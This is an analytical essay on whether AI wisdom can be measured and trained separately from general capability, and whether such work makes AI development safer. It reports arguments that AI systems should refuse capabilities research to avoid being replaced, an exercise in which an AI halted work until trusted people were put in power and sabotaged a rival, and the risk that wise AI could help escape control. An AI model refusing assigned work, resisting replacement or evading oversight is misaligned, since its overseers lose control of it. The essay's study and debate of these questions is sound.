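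### Wisdom and intelligence in people

Psychologists have measured wisdom since 1990, and many have also given their participants intelligence tests. In the Berlin group's method, a participant hears a problem such as "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away" and thinks aloud about what to consider and do. Trained raters score the answer on the five criteria of the Berlin model, two of which concern knowledge. Igor Grossmann and colleagues ask people to read about a conflict and describe how it might develop. Their raters look for six features, such as taking the perspectives of the people involved and recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

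A correlation measures the link between two sets of scores on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 counts as large in personality research, but it leaves 91 per cent of the variation unexplained.

*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) is a meta-analysis that includes 16 articles and unpublished projects on wisdom and intelligence. Dong and colleagues expected a small positive correlation between the two, because intelligence should help people gather information and learn from experience, but it isn't obvious why it should make them compassionate or willing to compromise. Earlier studies, including the Berlin group's, had mostly found positive correlations, which were larger for crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, than for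 fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. But many studies had found no significant correlation, and a few had found a negative one. Dong and colleagues cite the same 2012 study by Grossmann's group as an example of all three results.

Their summary of findings lists openness to new experience and well-being, but not intelligence, as traits that go with wisdom however researchers measure it. So a high IQ doesn't guarantee a high wisdom score, but several weaknesses in the tests make it hard to say how separate the underlying abilities are.

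According to Dong and colleagues, the correlations between tests of wisdom are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, much lower than one would expect if the tests all measured the same thing. *How to measure wisdom* compares four popular measures and explains that each represents a particular theory, and that the theories differ a great deal. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, see strong similarities between the theories but also say that findings depend considerably on how researchers define and measure wisdom. A test can therefore have a low correlation with IQ just because it measures wisdom poorly, even if wisdom is not separate from intelligence.

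Questionnaires could also hide a real link between wisdom and intelligence, because wise people know their limits and may rate themselves modestly, while foolish people may lack that insight and rate themselves highly. Performance tests such as the Berlin group's avoid this problem, but they can exaggerate the link. Like intelligence tests, they measure how well people do on a hard problem when trying their best, and the Berlin criteria reward knowledge directly, which gives people with more general knowledge an advantage.

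People reason more wisely in some situations than in others. Someone may be patient with a colleague's mistake but reason badly in a quarrel with her brother, so her response to a single dilemma is a poor guide to how wise she usually is. Most of the participants also lived in rich Western countries.

Research on rational thinking offers tests with clearer scoring. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that IQ tests leave out much of what people need to think well. He and his colleagues found that people who scored high on tests of cognitive ability were about as likely as others to judge evidence by whether it supported their own side. Other rational skills, such as reasoning about probabilities, correlate more strongly with intelligence. Someone who judges evidence fairly isn't necessarily wise, but one-sided judgment can lead to large errors, and intelligence seems to offer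 little protection against it.

The human evidence thus moderately supports the view that wisdom can be measured separately from general intelligence. It may be a poor guide to AI, though, because the people in these studies all had human brains and decades of human experience. Language models differ much more in size and training, so general capability could account for far more of the variation in their judgment.

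### Correcting for unreliable tests

Random errors in two tests make the abilities they measure look more separate than they are. Suppose researchers give many models a wisdom test and find that the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with an index of general capability. Since 0.8² is 0.64, 36 per cent of the variation in wisdom seems to be independent of capability.

But the wisdom score comes from a few raters and has a reliability of only 0.7, while the index has a reliability of 0.95. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

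*r* (corrected) = 0.8 / √(0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.98

The square of 0.98 is about 0.96, so only about 4 per cent of the variation in wisdom remains independent. Most of the variation that had seemed specific to wisdom was noise in the ratings.

The result depends heavily on the reliability figure. If more raters had produced a reliability of 0.9 and the observed correlation had still been 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 0.87 and the independent share would be about 25 per cent. The result is also uncertain because the sample of models is small. With 30 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. After correction with the original reliability figure, the independent share could be anywhere from zero to 43 per cent. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as unrelated, and many of them are successive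 versions from the same few companies.

The correction makes less difference to the human results. Suppose a wisdom test correlates at 0.2 with an IQ test whose reliability is 0.9, and at 0.3 with another wisdom test. If "wisdom" means whatever the two wisdom tests have in common, we can treat 0.3 as the first wisdom test's reliability. The corrected correlation is then 0.2 / √(0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.38, and the independent share falls only from 96 to 85 per cent.

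The correction also can't remove errors that the two measures share. If raters give higher wisdom scores to well-written advice, and more capable models write better, the correlation between wisdom scores and capability will partly reflect writing quality. A corrected correlation of 0.98 could then mean that capability and writing quality are nearly the same thing, so it wouldn't settle whether capability and wisdom are.

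### What a general factor in benchmarks can show

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Statisticians call what the benchmark scores have in common a general factor. The more of the variation in scores this factor explains, the less there seems to be for separate abilities such as wisdom to explain.

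This reasoning has a gap, because a large general factor is informative only about the skills that the benchmarks include. Suppose every pair among ten benchmarks correlates at 0.7. The general factor then explains (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10, or 73 per cent, of the total variation. Now replace one benchmark with a wisdom test that has no correlation with the other nine. The general factor still explains (1 + 8 × 0.7) / 10, or 66 per cent, of the total variation, but none of the variation in wisdom scores. Most of the benchmarks that Mineault and colleagues collected tested planning, logical reasoning and similar skills, so a general factor drawn from them would provide little evidence about judgment.

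Adding a wisdom test to the index would help, but comparing old models with new ones would be misleading. Models improved at nearly everything between 2023 and 2026, so almost any two abilities will correlate across those years, as they would in a group that mixed small children with teenagers. It is more informative to compare models that were released at about the same time and have similar general scores. If their wisdom scores differ by more than chance would produce, something other than general capability must be responsible.

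The results on research judgment described earlier hint at such differences, but the margins of error in Baig and colleagues' test were too wide to rank the models. The ratio of task lengths that Mineault and colleagues calculated barely changed as models improved. General ability therefore seems to have improved without self-correction improving, if the ratio is a good indicator of self-correction.

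### Self-monitoring in models of similar ability

Researchers have better evidence on one component of wisdom, knowing when one's answers are likely to be wrong. The M-ratio measures this ability in a model, adjusting for the model's skill at the task. A ratio of 1 means the model monitors itself as well as expected for that skill.

Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Cacioli in which models with similar task performance differed substantially in M-ratio, as did models whose stated confidence was about equally accurate on average. Ranking the models by M-ratio could reverse the order produced by another common measure of confidence that doesn't separate self-monitoring from task skill. In other research, models of similar size from different families also differed clearly in self-monitoring. One would expect these results if self-monitoring could be measured separately from task skill.

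Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, provide further evidence. Liu and colleagues report that these models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning improved models' answers but made their assessments of those answers less accurate. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model assessed its own answers more accurately than the larger ones did. That study used only tasks in which models manipulate digits, so the pattern may not hold for advice on a treaty or a medical treatment.

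Other findings favour the view that self-monitoring improves by default, as it should if general progress brings wisdom with it. Larger models generally monitor themselves better, though researchers have mostly tested either quite small models or commercial ones whose size is secret. In another study, GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how it had weighed the factors in a decision, while older models such as GPT-4o were not.

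Some of the differences between models may come from how researchers measure confidence. When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of their answers fall on three numbers. Giving the same models a scale from 0 to 20 consistently raised their M-ratios. Studies using models' own confidence ratings found M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92, while a study using the probabilities models assigned to their words found 0.85 to 1.05. The studies also tested different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, a fair comparison of two models requires measuring their confidence in the same way.

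A model can also monitor itself well in one subject and poorly in another. Cacioli found that a model's M-ratio varied between fields, so self-monitoring may not be a single skill that a developer can improve everywhere at once. Johnson and colleagues add that confidence tests can separate task skill from metacognition, but they come from well-defined laboratory tasks, which lack the richness of everyday problems. A model that knows which trivia questions it is likely to get wrong may still not notice that a prime minister has asked the wrong question.

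### Early evidence from changing the models

Comparisons between companies' models can't show what caused a difference in judgment, because the companies use different data, designs and training methods. Comparing two versions of the same model comes closer to an experiment on whether judgment and task skill can change separately. Cacioli compared two versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model family. One had only learned to predict text, and the other had been trained further to follow instructions. They were almost equally good at the tasks, but the second had a slightly lower M-ratio (a measure of self-monitoring), especially on science questions. The further training may therefore have harmed self-monitoring a little without making the model worse at the tasks.

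Cacioli also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In models trained to follow instructions, this changed either task skill or self-monitoring, depending on the model family, while the other stayed stable. This is evidence that one can change without the other, although changing a setting is very different from teaching a model to judge well.

Training can also push wisdom and general intelligence in opposite directions. When researchers trained small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, the small models became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A developer who wants wiser models needs training that improves judgment without a matching gain in general ability. There are some signs that this is possible. Rewarding models for accurate self-assessment, in addition to the usual rewards, consistently improved how faithfully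 they expressed uncertainty.

Other evidence suggests that training in self-monitoring also raises general capability. Liu and colleagues cite research in which teaching a model to check its own work improved its reasoning. A gain in self-monitoring therefore isn't enough to establish separability by intervention. We also need to know how much general ability rose, and whether self-monitoring improved more than that rise would normally produce.

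Wisdom is conceptually distinct from general intelligence, and in people the two can be measured at least partly separately. In AI, researchers have shown that some forms of self-monitoring can be measured separately from general intelligence, but they have not shown this for wise judgment as a whole. The evidence that interventions can change wisdom separately from intelligence consists of small or narrow results.

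### An experiment on training

A developer could test separability by intervention directly. She would start with one model, make 40 copies and assign ten at random to each of four groups. Every group that received training would use the same amount of computing:

- The wisdom group would practise on unfamiliar decisions, such as whether a mayor should accept an offer for the town's water company that expires in a week. Following a suggestion by Johnson and colleagues, each model would name a strategy as well as give an answer, and would earn a reward only if both were good.
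- The technical group would practise mathematics and programming.
- The writing group would see the same decisions as the wisdom group, but earn rewards only for clear and tactful prose.
- The comparison group would get no further training.

The technical group would show how much wisdom comes with ordinary capability training. The writing group would show how far a model's wisdom score can rise through better prose and familiarity with the format. Each group needs ten separately trained copies because two training runs with the same method can produce different results, which testing one model on thousands of questions wouldn't reveal.

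Afterwards, all 40 models would take the same wisdom and capability tests. The wisdom tests should cover subjects that none of the groups practised. If the training cases were about towns and companies, the tests could be about hospitals and armies. Raters shouldn't know which group an answer came from. The developer should fix the tests and the method of analysis in advance, so that she can't choose whichever measure favours her.

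She could then calculate the extra gain in wisdom as

*E = ΔW − b × ΔC*

where *ΔW* is a group's gain in wisdom over the comparison group, *ΔC* is its gain in capability, and *b* is the number of wisdom points that normally come with one point of capability. Suppose the technical group gains 6 points in capability and 3 in wisdom, so *b* is 0.5. The wisdom group gains 9 points in wisdom and 2 in capability. Its extra gain is 9 − 0.5 × 2, or 8 points. If the writing group gained 5 points in wisdom and none in capability, then 5 of those 8 points may come from better prose and familiarity with the format, which leaves 3.

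If the scores of copies within a group typically vary by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the difference between two groups of ten has a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. Three points would then probably be a real effect, while 1.5 could easily be luck. In practice the margin would be somewhat wider, because *b* is also an estimate. It would also help to estimate *b* a second time by comparing successive general versions of the model, since mathematics and programming are only part of general progress.

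| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The wisdom group gains clearly more wisdom than its rise in capability and the writing group's gain would explain | Wisdom is separable by intervention, at least for this model and method |
| The wisdom group gains wisdom and capability in the usual proportion | The wisdom training was ordinary capability training |
| The technical group gains as much wisdom as the wisdom group | General progress may be enough to bring wisdom |
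| The writing group's wisdom scores rise as much as the wisdom group's | The tests reward good writing, and the developer has to fix them first |
| The wisdom group improves only on the kinds of decisions it practised | The models learned those cases, not general judgment |

If the wisdom group's capability score rises by 1 point with a margin of error of 1.9, the true rise could be nearly 3 points, so the developer can't report that capability was unaffected just because the change wasn't statistically significant. She should decide beforehand how large a rise she would accept, then run enough copies to rule out a larger one.

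After a positive result, the developer should repeat the experiment on larger models, because training that helps a small model may add nothing to one that already has good judgment. She should also put the wiser models through another round of ordinary training to see whether the gain survives. If ordinary progress adds half a wisdom point a month, a lasting gain of 3 points would put her models six months ahead.

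A negative result would mainly be evidence against the training method, because the rewards may have been poor or the cases too similar to each other. But if several quite different methods failed in the same way, and the tests were reliable enough to detect a useful gain, the funder would have good reason to think that wisdom can't rise much faster than general capability.

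## Judging whether work on wisdom makes AI development safer

Training can make the world more dangerous even if it raises a model's wisdom by more than its effect on general capability would explain. The small gain in capability might be in hacking, or the people who get the wiser model might use it to seize power. A funder therefore has to compare the gain in wisdom with the gain in hazardous capabilities, meaning skills that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into computer networks, designing weapons, manipulating people and speeding up AI research.

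### A test for differential progress

A project is differential if it raises wise judgment relative to hazardous capability by more than ordinary progress does. Let *ΔW* and *ΔH* be the wisdom and hazard that the project adds, and let *w* and *h* be what ordinary progress adds in a month. The project passes if

*ΔW / ΔH > w / h*

Suppose ordinary progress adds 1 unit of wisdom and 2 units of hazard a month. One team trains advisers to notice when a user has left out a crucial fact, which adds 6 units of wisdom and 2 of hazard. The project's ratio of wisdom to hazard is 3, compared with 0.5 for ordinary progress, so it passes. Another team makes models reason better about everything, which adds 3 units of wisdom and 6 of hazard. Its ratio is the same as that of ordinary progress, so the team has delivered three months of ordinary progress at once.

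For a real project, the funder could estimate these numbers by testing models for wisdom and for dangerous skills before and after training. Her choice of units doesn't matter, because doubling every wisdom score doubles both ratios. But she has to decide how to weigh a gain in hacking against a gain in weapon design, and someone who already wants to fund a project can easily choose weights that favour it.

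### Why a good ratio is not enough

A project can pass merely because ordinary progress adds so little wisdom relative to hazard. In a discussion of Forethought's *AI for Epistemics*, Wei Dai lists manipulating people, through flattery and plausible arguments, among the fields that AI already speeds up far more than philosophy. If ordinary progress adds 10 units of hazard for each unit of wisdom, a project that adds 2 units of wisdom passes with twice the usual ratio of wisdom to hazard, even if it also adds 10 units of hazard.

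The ratio also leaves out time. Suppose wisdom is now 10, hazard is 20, and a catastrophe becomes possible once hazard reaches 40. Ordinary progress again adds 1 unit of wisdom and 2 of hazard each month.

| What the project adds | Months until hazard reaches 40 | Wisdom at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no project) | 10 | 20 |
| 6 wisdom, 2 hazard | 9 | 25 |
| 6 wisdom, 8 hazard | 6 | 22 |
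| 3 wisdom, 6 hazard | 7 | 20 |

The project that adds 6 units of wisdom and 8 of hazard passes the test, with a ratio of 0.75. It yields 2 extra units of wisdom at the dangerous moment but shortens preparation by four months, which parliaments need to pass laws and safety researchers need to finish experiments. The project that adds 3 units of wisdom and 6 of hazard shortens preparation by three months and yields no extra wisdom at the dangerous moment, even though its ratio looks neutral.

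Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers working in parallel can do 900 of them in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If human-level AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years, because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project advances alignment more than it advances capability.

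One unconvinced reader replied that nearly everything anyone does affects when advanced AI arrives, and that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build it, often matter more. Another expected safety methods that work on today's AI to produce helpers for the next round of research. The second reply is promising for wisdom. If good advisers could shorten the 25-year pieces of work to 20 years, that would justify losing two years. But nobody has shown that AI can speed up slow conceptual work that much. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take at least several decades.

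Soares is more favourable towards theoretical work, although it too might speed up AI. He thinks it makes more progress on the slow pieces, and that its researchers are less likely to publish methods that others can immediately use to build stronger models. Research on what makes philosophical reasoning good would probably have both advantages, but a new training method for better judgment might not.

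### Leong's case for a wisdom explosion

Some people think that work on wisdom would pass any reasonable safety test. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (2024), Chris Leong proposes that developers aim for a "wisdom explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. Wiser people are better at recognising good advice and seeing which assumptions to question, so each gain in wisdom would make the next one easier. Leong prefers a group of cooperating organisations in which people and AI systems improve each other's judgment, and he doesn't expect a wisdom explosion to happen inside a single AI system.

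History offers some support for such a loop. *AI for Epistemics* describes the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as times when good thinking led to better thinking. But the Scientific Revolution also led to machine guns and nuclear weapons, so such a loop can have very large side effects. It also needs a way to tell wise advice from foolish. Leong grants that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom, but answers that training for wisdom just takes more care. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from Forethought, gives a reason to doubt that care is enough. If developers use AI systems to judge other AI systems, small errors in the early judges may grow unnoticed with each round.

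Leong's argument that a wisdom explosion would be safer has several premises, and each can be true or false separately from the others.

**Work on wisdom has fewer capability side effects.** Leong's main reason is that wisdom may not need a powerful base model, the general model that developers start from. He says the wisest people we know don't all have enormous intellectual "firepower", which fits the weak correlations between wisdom and IQ. But all those people have human brains, so the comparison doesn't show how capable a model must be to become wise. Small models did almost as well as large ones at listing the considerations in a moral dilemma, though a wise decision also requires weighing them.

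Leong weakens this premise in a footnote. He had hoped that a wisdom explosion would need less capability than an intelligence explosion and so could come first, but he concedes that OpenAI's o1 makes this less likely. That early reasoning model showed that using more computing when answering can greatly improve results. If wise answers also take a lot of computing, a weak and cheap model won't be enough. Longer thinking could equally bring an intelligence explosion within reach of smaller base models, which would remove the head start Leong hoped for. Reasoning models have since become standard, so his concession matters more now than when he wrote it. In later comments, Leong worries that most wisdom capabilities "might be acceleratory", and that a lack of them may be a bottleneck for AI capability in general.

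Leong argues that reckless people are less likely to value wisdom, especially if they have to give up some capability to get it. That is plausible for intellectual humility but much less so for strategy, which Leong also counts as wisdom. One of his examples is a coalition of AI safety groups that plans, coordinates and persuades wisely. A reckless company would also want to plan and coordinate well. It might skip training a model to express uncertainty but spend heavily on training it to predict a competitor's next move.

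**They are worse at producing it.** The people in Leong's system help choose the examples and judge the results, so foolish people would tend to produce a foolish system, or at least take longer to produce a wise one. This seems right for an organisation that starts from nothing. But Leong's case against an intelligence explosion begins with the claim that AI capabilities inevitably spread, because researchers publish, the open-source community is strong and companies struggle to stop spies. Wise models would spread in the same ways, and someone who steals a finished model doesn't need the judgment that went into making it.

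Reckless users may gain less from a wise AI adviser because they use it badly. A mayor seeking re-election, for example, may ask only how to attack her opponent and never whether the town's water is safe. Leong admits that this protection weakens as systems improve, because a capable adviser can tell users what they should be asking. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, whose competition entry also won a prize from AI Impacts, recommend this feature for governments. It helps careless users most, and some of them will have bad intentions. Leong thinks reckless users might ignore such advice, and some surely would.

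A wise AI system might help irresponsible people who acquire it see how foolish they have been. Leong imagines that they would then delete it, hand it to someone more responsible or start behaving more responsibly themselves. He also hopes that responsible people could use such systems to persuade others without manipulating them.

There is a good argument for this premise where the danger comes from mistakes. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors", because very few powerful people want a takeover but many underestimate the chance of one. The essay's estimate of the probability would fall by more than half if people held well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's estimate, but it shows how much could depend on whether a reckless leader is mistaken or ruthless. A leader who wrongly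 thinks his AI system is safe may change course when a trusted adviser shows him the evidence, but one who is knowingly trying to rule for life has no such mistake to correct.

Psychologists' findings don't settle which kind of leader is more common. Johnson and colleagues note that wiser people are more inclined to serve the common good, but some link is almost inevitable because several of the main psychological models define wisdom as including moral concern. So a developer who trains only foresight and self-checking can't assume that concern for others will follow.

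### Good judgment in the wrong hands

Wisdom in Johnson and colleagues' sense helps someone fulfil their values but doesn't determine what those values are, as Seth Herd pointed out in an online comment on their paper. For example, an AI might advise a president who wants to stay in office after his final term. It might warn him not to arrest the opposition leader, because similar arrests in other countries brought huge crowds onto the streets, and suggest that he first replace two members of the election commission whose terms end in spring, when few people will notice. By the president's standards, this is excellent advice because it avoids a large error in an unfamiliar, high-stakes situation.

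Access to such advice will probably be unequal at first. *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that computing power will become a bottleneck for building these tools once AI systems do most of the research and programming. Whoever can pay for the most computing, such as a leading AI company or a rich government, would then build the best tools. The essay warns that the owner could use better information to gain money or political influence, then use those gains to stay ahead. If an investor earns 15 per cent a year while her rivals earn 10, after ten years she will have 56 per cent more than a rival who started with the same amount. A government can similarly gain from knowing which allies are about to desert it.

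A reader of Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) described a worse possibility, in which a government with authoritarian tendencies gets the first system with superior strategic insight and uses it to make its power permanent. The government wouldn't need to deceive its citizens, and it might never reveal that the system exists. *AI for Epistemics* mentions a variant in which an elite keeps accurate beliefs for itself and deliberately leaves everyone else confused. Dai adds that advanced AI may favour concentrated power no matter who gets the first tools.

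Defenders would have some advantages, because it is often easier to check whether a proposed law concentrates power than to invent one that does so without looking suspicious. If parliaments, courts and newspapers have similar tools, they can examine what a government proposes. But they can check only what they can see, and the president's plan to replace two officials looks quite ordinary. Forethought therefore suggested in a 2024 essay that it may be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

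The same model can pass or fail the safety test depending on who receives it. If a ministry keeps a planning system secret, the ministry gets most of the gain in wisdom while everyone else bears most of the hazard. A funder who pays only for research and sets no conditions on access has no influence over how the gain and hazard are distributed.

Wise AI could also be dangerous without anyone directing it. Forethought's 2024 essay compares the knowledge that developers can use for their goals with the knowledge that an AI system can use for its own. If training increases the system's usable knowledge more than the developers', a takeover becomes more likely, because the system can use powers that people lack or don't know about. For example, the ability to recognize plans that usually fail is useful in an adviser, but it would leave people fewer mistakes to catch if the system were trying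 to escape their control.

### What if the work succeeds too early?

Better judgment can raise general capability even if all its users mean well. Dai has asked people who work on AI for epistemics whether models can learn to reason well where data is scarce without becoming much more capable at everything else. If they can't, he wants to know how to keep the work from succeeding before people are ready in other areas, such as alignment.

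Suppose a new method lets a model learn from 100 examples what it now learns from 100,000. A few hundred good arguments might then be enough to teach it philosophy. But there are also only a few hundred public accounts of successful attacks on power grids, and only a few thousand people know how to run a leading AI laboratory. The method would help with those subjects as much as with ethics. It would make the model both wiser and more dangerous, and perhaps remove the weakness that now slows automated AI research.

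Developers can work on judgment without creating a new way for models to learn. They can collect examples of good reasoning about particular questions, or use scaffolding, the prompts, workflows and tools placed around a model. For example, a workflow that makes three copies of a model argue about a treaty doesn't change the model itself. Such a workflow also tends to carry over to other tasks less than a new way of learning would, though one that improves a treaty might still improve a plan for a cyberattack.

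One reader of *AI for AI for Epistemics* thinks the trade-off is hard to avoid, because much of good research is seeing what the problem is, what people already know about it and what follows. Getting better at reaching accurate beliefs in general would therefore also improve research. But the reader doubts that capability must rise one for one with the quality of beliefs. Herd likewise expects checks on a model's own thinking to be a major source of capability gains. He says people seem as clever as they do partly because they catch many of their first mistakes, and language models do little of this unless told to.

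Dai has also looked for a historical link between philosophical and technological skill. He mentions England, which he credits with inventing analytic philosophy and starting the Industrial Revolution. However, the Industrial Revolution came more than a century earlier, so analytic philosophy can hardly have caused it. He cites present-day China as evidence against a strong link, because he considers it technologically competitive without a comparably strong philosophical tradition. He suspects that logic and the philosophy of science gave technology a one-time boost that it no longer needs. If so, better philosophy might now have few side effects on technology, which would be good news for the funder. This evidence comes from only a handful of countries, and AI systems may not follow the human pattern.

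This problem arises in a competition entry by Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel, which proposed improving "cross-context deduction", roughly the ability to draw a conclusion from premises that a model has encountered in separate places. A model might combine a discovery about the nervous system of octopuses with an old argument about pain, and conclude that a farming method is cruel. The same skill might let it combine a remark in a chemistry textbook with a table in a shipping manual and work out how to obtain a poison.

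Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, liked the approach of choosing a well-defined capability and asking whether to advance it. But Nguyen guessed that success would be bad overall, because it would advance dangerous capabilities more than the benefit to philosophy could justify. Nguyen was very unsure about this, and nobody has measured the effect. Researchers could measure it by training a small model on the skill, then comparing how much it improves on philosophical problems and on harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, such as inferring a recipe for a dye from scattered facts. If it improved equally on both, Popper and von Stengel's claim that the skill is particularly useful for philosophy would be much weaker.

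The worry may also be less urgent if large companies are already working on the same method, because a small project then brings it forward by very little. Leong suggests something like this when he wonders whether acceleration still matters now that AI systems may be improving their successors anyway. But if others would soon have done the work, the project also adds little wisdom, and a funder who discounts the hazard for this reason has to discount the wisdom too.

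The opposite mistake is to wait until the benefits come too late. Leong fears that his idea may have been a "great plan" for November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers can write secret test questions, record experts' decisions and agree on who gets access now, because this preparation has little effect on capability. They can hold back a powerful training method until alignment and security have caught up. Waiting only works if they agree beforehand what would count as ready, since a company with a finished method will be under pressure to use it.

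### Side effects by kind of work

Forethought's 2024 essay suggests a rough way to predict side effects. It contrasts "understanding", such as forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with "building", such as coding, AI research, biological engineering and robotics. Building usually has faster feedback and more precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialised parts and provokes less political bias. A method that corrects political bias should therefore help a policy analyst more than a chip designer. The essay notes exceptions to all four differences. The contrast also doesn't help predict misuse, because understanding includes geopolitical strategy, which can be misused.

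The following estimates are based on argument, since nobody has measured the side effects of all five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Likely side effects | Main reason | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Small | It mostly changes how sure a model claims to be, not what it can do | Show the confidence to people, and don't use it to steer agents |
| Error detection | Small in a tool for readers, large in an agent | Agents that fix their own mistakes can finish longer tasks, including harmful ones | Start with errors in arguments and plans that people have written |
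| Conceptual reasoning | Anywhere from small to large | An answer to one moral question has few other uses, but a general method of inference has many | Work on particular questions, such as the welfare of farmed fish |
| Strategic planning | Large | It is as useful to an autocrat or a reckless company as to anyone else | Give rival institutions access at the same time |
| Persuasion | Large | The same skill can spread false beliefs | Reward a model only when people's beliefs become more accurate |

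Work on error detection calls for caution because it can also make AI better at harmful tasks. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step cyberattack right 95 per cent of the time completes the attack with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If it learns to catch and fix half its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5 per cent and its chance of completing the attack rises to 60 per cent. Calibration can have the same effect if the agent uses its confidence to decide which steps to recheck. The skills that Gabriel Recchia wants to train, such as noticing when small errors add up, would help people supervise AI, but an agent also needs them for long tasks. Another reader of Soares's note sees the same problem in scalable oversight, which means methods that help people check AI work they couldn't check alone. These methods often make models more capable if they work well.

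Forethought wants models to be much better at persuading people of true things than of things in general. Developers can easily test whether a model changed someone's mind, but it is harder to test whether the new belief is true, so careless training will reward any kind of persuasion. Suppose people answer 60 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly on their own, 72 per cent after talking to a model that tries to inform them, and 45 per cent after talking to the same model when it tries to mislead them. The model can raise accuracy by 12 points but lower it by 15, so it can do more harm than good. A developer who reported only the rise to 72 per cent would make the project look safer than it is.

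## Would wise AI advisers recommend slowing down?

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Wei Dai proposes deliberately making AI systems better at strategic planning, although such planning can have large side effects. He suggests that systems with good enough strategic judgment may recognise that they aren't yet skilled enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to safely attempt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. They could then help people arrange a worldwide pause.

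Dai had previously put his hopes in philosophical competence. He reasoned that aligned AI systems would want to help people align the next generation, but would by default be too bad at philosophy to do it well. He now thinks fixing this may be too hard. Like philosophy, strategy gets little feedback from reality, but it may be much easier to train, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and models can build on the smaller-scale strategy they already learn. The task is also more modest, because to recommend a pause, a system only has to recognize that it can't answer the philosophical questions yet.

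### Reasons for an AI system to hold back

AI systems may also have reasons of their own for caution. David Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that models that work on better AI "are not actually self-improving, they are just creating future replacements". The company will discard the old model as soon as the new one is ready, and the new one may have different goals. A model that doesn't care about its own survival still has reason to hold back if it cares about anything its successor might neglect. Manheim wrote the essay largely for future AI systems to read.

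Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that people have the same incentive. Without a breakthrough in alignment, any person or AI that builds an AI more capable than itself may create a powerful competitor. Salib argues that a system's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. A system that can improve itself before it recognises the risk may go ahead, unaware of the danger. If it recognises the risk but can't yet align a successor, it should hold back. Once it can align a successor, it no longer has this reason to wait. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. In these terms, Dai wants AI systems to recognise the risk before they can improve themselves.

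A successor aligned with an older AI system's goals is safe for the older system, but it is safe for people only if those goals were good. One reader of Manheim's post guesses that the first AI system as good at research as a top human will easily find ways to become more capable without changing its values much, for example by choosing new material to learn from. Another reader thinks AI systems will face the same pressure to race as companies do, since a system that refuses may expect a rival's system to go ahead anyway. A third replied that people race partly because they doubt the danger, and that AI systems will doubt it less as they get better at thinking.

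Some readers had seen this happen in tabletop exercises. In one, the misaligned AI systems refused to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. In another, the American AI stopped capabilities work until the laboratories put people it trusted in power, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show that people playing an AI system can see the incentive to slow down, but they are weak evidence of what a real system would do.

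Anthropic briefly raises the same possibility in *When AI builds itself*, which describes a future in which AI systems design their successors without people. The models might find new solutions to alignment, and if they didn't, they could be "sufficiently wise to halt development". But small misalignments could also compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Anthropic says alignment in this future is among the things it is least certain about.

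Manheim wants AI systems to refuse such work, but admits that a company can retrain them until they comply. Dai expects companies to correct refusal with their usual methods. He considers it a form of misalignment, because the system isn't doing what its developers intend. He also doubts that AI systems will be strategically competent enough to refuse, since many people keep working on AI capabilities too. He prefers systems that argue for a pause and work with people to bring it about.

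### What has to go right

For advice to lead to a pause, four things must hold:

- The near-human systems are aligned well enough to advise honestly, and don't use their strategic skill to take over.
- Their advice is sound, so they recommend a pause if the danger is real and don't if it isn't.
- The people who can stop the work hear the advice and act on it.
- Rival companies and governments get the same advice, and each knows that the others do.

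Suppose each condition has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If better training raises the chance of the second condition alone to 90 per cent, the total rises only to 31 per cent. A funder who pays for wiser advice therefore also has to care about who receives it. One reader of Dai's essay expects strategic competence to improve along with general capability. He thinks the neglected work is developing reasoning that different advisers and their users can all check and trust, which requires auditing and new institutions.

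### How the advice could fail

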